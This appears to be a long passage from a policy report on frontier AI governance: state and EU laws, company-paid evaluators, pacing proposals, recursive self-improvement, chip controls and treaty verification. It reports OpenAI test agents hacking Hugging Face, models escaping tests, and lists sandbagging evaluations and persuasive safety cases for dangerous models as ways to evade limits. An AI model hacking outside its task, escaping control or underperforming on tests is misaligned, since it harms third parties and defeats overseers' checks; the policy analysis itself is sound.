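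| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Register, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Above that threshold, test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure |

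The penalties differ far more than the duties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

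In the American Enterprise Institute's view, none of these laws fits the July attack well, and the state laws would not have required OpenAI to report it. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it's unclear how far the Act covers an accident in a developer's own test.

### Inspectors chosen and paid by the company

Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. If they earn as much, and the money comes from Anthropic's backers, they will have a reason to keep those backers happy.

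In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the objection about METR. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

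METR depends less on Anthropic's money than this might suggest. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, although AI companies do give it free access to their models. It has also published findings that embarrass Anthropic, including the October review. But the risk was low then, and an evaluator who finds something that could cost a company billions will face much more pressure.

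The companies recognise part of the problem. OpenAI's rules for assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic is paying Accenture but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Good evidence for pooled funding comes from another industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful,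 and the factories polluted less.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund without choosing who inspects them. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because there is no standard way to measure misalignment and few organisations have the skill to do the work. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

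### Whether companies should shape their own regulation

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and that all his proposals might be good ideas, but he mainly objects to the industry designing its own supervision. Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, a requirement that would burden its competitors more. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

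Amodei asks governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and a government that could block a model's release would have power over Anthropic too, so it is unfair to call the whole plan self-regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said in June that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. Karpf's description fits the Accord much better, since the companies promised to supervise themselves and face no stated penalty if they don't.

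Companies also have knowledge that legislators need, and a rule written without their help might require pointless tests. But governments can gradually come to depend on companies for that knowledge. The FAA, which Amodei uses as a model for AI regulation, let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, partly because they had the expertise. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Legislators can listen to Anthropic's advice, but they will also need technical staff who can tell when it is wrong.

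### Information the public doesn't get

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are meant to solve this by examining the private evidence and publishing their conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators, who may be unable to show why they reached a worrying conclusion.

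The secrecy has a purpose, because thieves also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but every organisation with deep access to an unreleased model gives thieves another place to steal its secrets from.

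Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for secrecy than security, because a company could use it to hide almost anything embarrassing. An independent body could decide which redactions security really requires. Until one exists, readers' best protection is the inspectors' right to say that a redaction affects a conclusion.

### The power to stop a project

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inspections may achieve little if their findings rarely influence decisions. Suppose evaluators would notice a dangerous fault 60% of the time, and the company would act on half of their warnings. Inspection would then prevent 30% of such faults from causing harm. Better access that raised detection to 80% would increase this to 40%. If detection stayed at 60% but a regulator acted on 90% of the warnings, inspection would prevent 54%.

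Publicity can substitute for some of that power. A company that ignores a published warning may lose customers and staff, may lose lawsuits, and would struggle to claim afterwards that it hadn't been warned. Publicity works best when the danger develops slowly, because a report published three months later can't help stop a model that is about to escape from a test.

The power to block a release would also come too late in that case, because the model would still be inside the company. OpenAI had not released the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors could have stopped that attack only if they had been watching the test with the power to shut it down, or if OpenAI had needed someone's permission to run it. Amodei's November proposals move towards requiring permission by letting the government block risky training, which would give it some control over how fast a company can advance.

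## Slowing the development of more capable AI

*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A government that could block training would have one way to do this. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported pacing in September 2026. No leading company agreed to a full pause when campaigners asked for one three and a half years earlier.

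### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Bengio. Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Within about a year of the letter, Anthropic and Google had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

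Some companies instead promised to pause under certain conditions. Each company judged for itself whether those conditions were met and could later drop the promise, as Anthropic did.

The next large appeal came from employees of AI companies, who published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes its reception a day later. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by August 2, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found a rival. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they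 wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That made the letter much easier to sign than the one from 2023.

The attack had already changed Altman's tone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

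On September 12, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Musk answered "Dario is right", Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis also supported a coordinated slowdown. The four agreed on the aim, but not on how much to slow down or who would decide. Altman matched Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, but Musk made no commitments in his reply. Musk competes with Anthropic but also earns money from it, because it is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

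Altman explained his position more fully a day later, and Kanchwala quotes him in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* as saying that pacing means accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping. Altman wrote that "Pacing will be well worth this cost" and that competition should never justify recklessness. OpenAI now prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument that something is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Earlier safety frameworks focused on finished models. OpenAI writes and judges the safety cases itself, and Altman did not say how long a weak one would delay a run.

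Three weeks later Altman seemed to pull back. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) describes him as resisting Anthropic's call for slower development. He was willing to accept the risks of misuse, scams and hacks, but in September he had called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable". He can want wide public access to today's models and more caution in building the next ones without contradicting himself, although a serious enough hack would be hard to call acceptable.

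### Why AI that builds AI became the target

The 2023 letter set its limit at GPT-4. By 2026, people who wanted a slowdown were more worried about recursive self-improvement, because it could shorten the time between one model and the next. Safety staff would have less time to study each model and would understand less of how AI had built it. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) notes that government would also have too little time. Legislators can't respond to a model if passing a bill takes longer than building its successor, and a regulator who reads quarterly reports could miss what happens between them.

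Amodei stresses that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build another, without anybody understanding the process. He calls this "full RSI", says AI can't do it yet, and thinks any company that tried would be acting dangerously.

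Limiting this one use of AI would also deprive the public of fewer benefits than a general slowdown would. A hospital could start using a new model immediately even if the company that built it had to wait before using it for research.

### Whether AI research is already speeding up

Amodei believes that AI's growing ability to build better AI has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. The public evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence that this is the cause.

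METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, or tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Models that can work alone for that long are more useful to researchers, but the trend doesn't show how much models have contributed to AI progress, because companies have also been spending far more on computing power.

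OpenAI's data give a clearer sign of acceleration. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown, so something besides the size of the models seems to have improved. The improvement could come from human ideas, better data or AI's own work. The figures cover only one company and one kind of text.

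In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

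Kavukcuoglu may have been describing changes since October. Both statements could also have been true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress steady.

A large gain in programming speed can also speed up research only a little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Suppose programming took up 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI made it eight times as fast. The other 70% would take as long as before, so the project would take about 74% of the original time and progress would be only 36% faster. Much larger gains would come when AI could also choose the experiments and interpret the results.

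The effect of limiting computing power depends on what drives AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as depending on computing power, including the power researchers use for experiments. In that model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth rate of the task length that METR measures. If that held now, such a slowdown would raise the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months, and task length would grow about threefold each year instead of tenfold. But the model assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress through better software alone, which is what most worries people who want a speed limit. If that assumption is wrong, a limit on computing power would slow progress less than the model predicts.

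### What a speed limit would measure

Leicht divides pacing into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress a company may make in a given time. Each depends on measuring something, and companies could get around every metric proposed so far.

| Measure | What would trigger a delay | How a company could avoid it |
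|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for research | Going over a set amount or share | Label experiments as work for customers, or find methods that need less power |
| Capability scores | A new model scores much higher than the last | Release many small improvements, or train the model to do badly on the test |
| Share of research done by AI | AI does more than a set share without human direction | Have employees approve work they don't understand |
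| Evidence of safety | The company can't make a good enough safety case | Write a persuasive case for a dangerous model |

Computing power is the easiest of these to count. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power for *inference* (running existing models). Some people who dislike regulation favour a milder version. Leicht mentions that Zuckerberg has suggested moving some of Meta's computing power from research to inference, and that Sacks has also become sceptical of recursive self-improvement. Limits on inputs could therefore attract wider political support than safety tests, though Leicht warns that they seem fairly easy to game.

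The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of existing AI. This would avoid slowing development before there was a reason to, but the government would have to notice quickly that a company had crossed a threshold, at a time when progress might be fastest.

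Amodei's main proposal is a waiting period. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would not be allowed to help improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The proposal still needs to define "significantly". If it meant a large jump in capabilities, a company could avoid the wait by making ten small jumps instead.

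He would also let the government block the training or internal use of a frontier model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure that limits arbitrary decisions. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply for the AI Futures Project, argues that the science of measuring risk is too weak to avoid disputed judgements. Lifland still supports the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

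The effect of a regulator's power to block AI models would depend heavily on who had the burden of proof. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but could not rule out misalignment. On that evidence, a regulator might block the models if the developer had to prove them safe, but would probably allow them if the regulator had to prove them dangerous.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would change

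If a company needs 90 days of research with its newest model to produce the next one, and then starts again immediately, it will produce about four generations a year. If researchers had to use the previous model during a 60-day waiting period, and this halved their speed, they would get 30 days' worth of work done during the wait and need another 60 days to finish. Each generation would then take 120 days, and the company would produce about three a year.

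The table also shows what would happen if AI became good enough to cut the research from 90 days to 45. It includes a 14-day wait because Anthropic has adopted one voluntarily.

| Wait | Generations a year (90 days of research each) | Generations a year (45 days of research each) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 14 days | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 90 days | 2.7 | 4.1 |

A fixed wait has more effect as research speeds up. Here a 90-day wait prevents about a third of the generations in the slower case and half in the faster one. If research stopped completely during the wait, the company could produce at most about four generations a year, however good its AI became. But fewer generations don't necessarily mean less progress, because the company could save up improvements and put more of them into each new model.

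Lifland's group has estimated the effect with a more detailed model, assuming that a 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small, which Lifland admits is generous. In the median result, AI that can do all AI research as well as the best people arrives about two months later than it otherwise would, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives 3.5 to 5 months later. Both figures are highly uncertain.

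Lifland estimates that the waiting period would provide less than half a year of extra time for alignment work, while Amodei wants one or two years. To provide that much, the agency would have to make the waiting period much longer or rely mostly on the power to block training.

Anthropic's 14 days would achieve even less, delaying the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks in Lifland's model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six more generations of Claude to get 84 days, but assumes that nothing improves during each wait. Lifland is more favourable about the experiment because it lets a company practise a method it may later need to use for longer.

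### Obstacles

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to train models less often might count as such an agreement. The ban is reasonable, because companies could use safety as an excuse to spend less on new models while charging the same prices for old ones. Because of the legal risk, Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. Constantin (2026) says in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

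Altman says OpenAI can begin without an exemption or a new law. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as writing safety cases, but two rivals that want to agree on a 60-day wait have a harder legal problem. Legislation would largely solve it, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

Companies may also make up lost time later. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it may extend the delay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland, using a model, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Researchers keep improving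 their methods during the delay, so the training run starts later but uses better methods. A company can therefore lose much of its lead by delaying while doing little to slow the technology.

A complete pause at the wrong time could achieve very little. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable. The essay recommends adjustable brakes, such as a cap on computing power that rises at a rate the government can change, or a tax that it can raise or lower. Companies would have fewer unused resources to deploy when the limit ended, but they would lobby constantly to loosen it.

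A limit on releases could merely keep the most capable models inside the companies that build them. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This protects the public from criminals who would misuse the models, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from using them in research after the 14 days. Amodei's waiting period also covers internal use, but outsiders can check this only if evaluators work inside the company.

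Even those evaluators would face difficult cases. Anthropic lets a new model do safety and security research during the 14 days. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, so a company could improve its models' capabilities and call the work alignment. A strict ban on such work would waste time that the slowdown was meant to provide for safety.

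### Critics on both sides

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, and that the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the November essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow only to 85. He objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same, and argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Stopping the car would save everyone in it, but if Anthropic stopped alone, other companies would keep developing AI. The argument therefore depends on how much Anthropic's example would persuade them to stop.

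Lifland also wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. This position follows from Lifland's view that making the risk very small will take many years, while Amodei believes one or two could make a large difference. Someone who agrees with Lifland has little reason to be satisfied with a 90-day wait. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly calls the standard that Anthropic sets for other companies "woefully inadequate".

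Others doubt the need to slow down or distrust the people asking for it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said on social media that big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, Scientific American reports. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance said it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" when AI companies begged the government to regulate them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026).

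DeepMind's October report gives the sceptics some support, since a company that sees no speed-up from AI has less reason to accept a limit on its pace. But if they are right that AI contributes hardly anything to research, researchers would lose little by using the previous model during a 60-day waiting period. They would lose more only as AI became important to their work, which is when the danger that worries Amodei would also grow. This defence of a waiting period doesn't extend to caps on computing power, which would slow human researchers as well.

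Leicht argues that people who want rapid progress should help design these limits. If AI advances much faster than the government can respond and an accident frightens politicians, he expects them to act bluntly, for example by shutting down a laboratory or banning new models. He thinks Congress and the White House might act even without a deal with China. A moderate speed limit could prevent such a crackdown if it slowed AI enough to prevent the accident.

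## International limits, bans and the spread of AI

Congress could make American companies slow down, but developers in other countries could continue, and anyone who had already downloaded a capable model could keep using it. A limit on the technology itself would have to work across borders, which is difficult because AI spreads in several ways, and governments can block some much more easily than others.

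### How AI spreads

Researchers publish many of their methods. Google's staff described the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, in a public 2017 paper. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the methods behind its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Employees also take ideas with them when they change jobs.

A developer can imitate a rival's model by *distillation*, which means training a new model on a better one's answers. Parekh, drawing on reports in The Information and The New York Times, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say the companies now put a statistical fingerprint in their models' text and send weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that if distillation became impossible, the American lead of three to six months could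 grow to nine.

Thieves could copy a model instead of imitating it. Its parameters are stored in a file, and a trillion of them take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Whoever copied the file would have the model without paying to train it and without its developer's monitoring.

Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce safeguards once they release the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), policymakers in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

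### A lead of three to seven months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a general index of ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows until somebody releases a better open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November.

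Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on an index by the research group Epoch AI, trails by 6 to 7 months. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models and, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

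The general estimate that open models are three months behind closed ones may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. Developers of closed models also have stronger models that they haven't released.

These lags limit what a few companies could achieve by pausing alone. If the leaders stopped and everyone else continued at their present speed, the others would catch up in about three months on general ability and six or seven months in cybersecurity. They would probably slow down, because they would have no better model to distil. At half speed, they would take six months to catch up on general ability. At a quarter speed, they would take a year, the low end of the one or two extra years Amodei wants.

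But the same dependence means that a limit on the leaders also slows the followers. A year's delay at the frontier would delay Chinese developers by a year if they could make progress only by copying, and not at all if they could do all the research themselves. DeepSeek's internal estimate suggests that the actual delay would be in between.

### Controlling chips

Advanced chips are much harder to copy than ideas or files. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

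The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but Chinese companies have smuggled chips in and rented others abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. A year-long investigation is slow compared with a three-month lead in AI. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but returned later that month.

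Renting computing power to Chinese companies was largely legal until November 19, when a new American rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

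The same rule formally removed a never-enforced export control on model parameters. American law therefore restricts chips far more tightly than the models trained on them.

Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips after they are sold. One way would be to have each chip answer a coded message from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia was not in Beijing, but not who was renting it or what they were using it for.

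Export controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. Parekh reports that Nvidia stopped all sales to China on November 17, and that Beijing is pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. Inspectors could account for Nvidia's chips from its sales records, but they would need China's cooperation to count Huawei's.

### What an inspector could verify

Large data centres are hard to hide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. Four buildings together had enough cooling for 286 megawatts. Blurred colours in one image suggested that fans were turning, and water vapour in another suggested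 that a cooling tower was running.

The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate Horinger's computing capacity. Their best guess was the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Satellites can therefore establish that Horinger is far smaller, but they couldn't show whether Huawei had doubled the number of chips there in breach of a treaty.

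| What an inspector wants to know | Possible evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a large AI data centre here? | Satellite images, electricity supply | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |
| How many chips does it hold? | Sales records, a count on site | Rough from outside, good from inside |
| Are the chips running? | Power meters, heat | Good |
| Are they training a new model or running an old one? | Computer logs, traffic between chips | Needs access to the machines, and a host could try to disguise the work |
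| Has someone found a more efficient method? | Interviews, informants, spying | Poor |
| Has someone copied the parameters elsewhere? | Security records | Poor |

A promise to keep certain data centers switched off would be the easiest to check. A promise to use them only for existing models would preserve more of AI's benefits, but inspectors would have to examine computers that hold company secrets and perhaps military secrets. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that eight American companies agreed in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Neither the United States nor China is likely to show the other's inspectors what runs on such machines.

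### The case for prohibition

People who think a slowdown is too weak want to ban superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, which doesn't restrict today's AI or set out how to enforce the ban.

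Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also signed. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, because it would strip every state of its sovereignty, so even governments that distrust one another could agree to a ban. He wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition.

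Browne's reasoning works if governments agree that nobody could control a superintelligence. But a government that believes it has, say, a 70% chance of controlling one and would then dominate its rivals may refuse the ban, or sign it and cheat. The main task for Browne's side is therefore to convince governments that the danger is real. A British ban would have some direct effect, since Google DeepMind is based in London, but the company could move the work to California.

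Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much more detailed treaty, because they think superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they want every large collection of advanced chips moved to places where several countries can monitor it. They suggest eight of the best chips of 2024 as a safe limit on what anyone may keep without supervision. They would also ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

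Researchers at their institute turned this into a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitored any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. People could keep using existing models. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table assumes that training runs at 40% of that rate.

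| Cluster | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years |
| 81,000 H100s (the estimate for Horinger) | 9 hours | 36 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips needs little more than a megawatt of electricity, so someone could hide it in an ordinary industrial building. A cluster that size could break the lower limit within a month, which is why the draft relies on tracking chips as well as watching buildings.

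The limits would also weaken as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits or stop the research. Stopping the research would be much more intrusive, because a person can work on a better algorithm with just a whiteboard.

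### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Supporters of a treaty often cite nuclear arms control, the best precedent for rivals accepting limits on a technology both considered decisive. Advanced chips also resemble enriched uranium, since only a few places can make them and large projects need a lot of them. Fudan University's analysis objects that missile silos are visible while AI training can happen secretly in private data centres. The study of Horinger partly answers this objection, because the data centres are visible too, even if the work inside them isn't.

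AI differs from nuclear weapons in other ways that make it harder to control. Unlike a warhead, a model can be copied as a computer file. A nuclear test can be detected because it shakes the ground, but training a dangerous model would look much like training a harmless one. Nuclear weapons also have hardly any civilian uses, so a government can accept a permanent ban on them more easily than a ban on AI, which could mean losing things like hospital software.

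Arms control agreements also take time to negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty in 1987. The missiles changed little in those six years. AI models would go through 24 generations in the same period at a rate of four a year, and researchers at Fudan University doubt that any agreement could keep up. Negotiators could reduce this problem by limiting chips and computing power instead of particular models.

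Browne considers AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He calls a nuclear weapon "ultimately an instrument rather than an agent", since it can't improve or copy itself or resist being switched off. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from superintelligence in a similar way.

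An AI treaty could be easier than nuclear disarmament in one respect, because a country that secretly builds an uncontrollable AI also endangers itself, while one that cheats on disarmament gains weapons it controls. However, states do not always join bans that might protect them. A treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, and none of the nine countries that have the weapons has joined. A coalition of countries without frontier AI developers could likewise agree to a ban that no country with such developers joins.

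### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China had not held official talks on AI safety for two years when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical.

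Such a channel would be most useful after something like the July attack. If the agents had broken into Chinese computers, American officials could have explained that an experiment had gone wrong and that their government was not behind it. But OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, so at first the officials would have had nothing to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI "always under human control". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Voice of America found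 no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even a signed agreement would be hard to verify, because software can carry out an attack the same way whether or not a person approved it.

None of this limits how capable AI may become. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The remote-access rule took effect on the day the leaders met. They are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

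Chinese officials distrust American talk of slowing down. In September, Beijing dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had given them some reason for distrust, since his essay calling for a slowdown also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise. Beijing may see a proposal to slow down together, while the United States withholds chips from China, as a plan to keep China behind.

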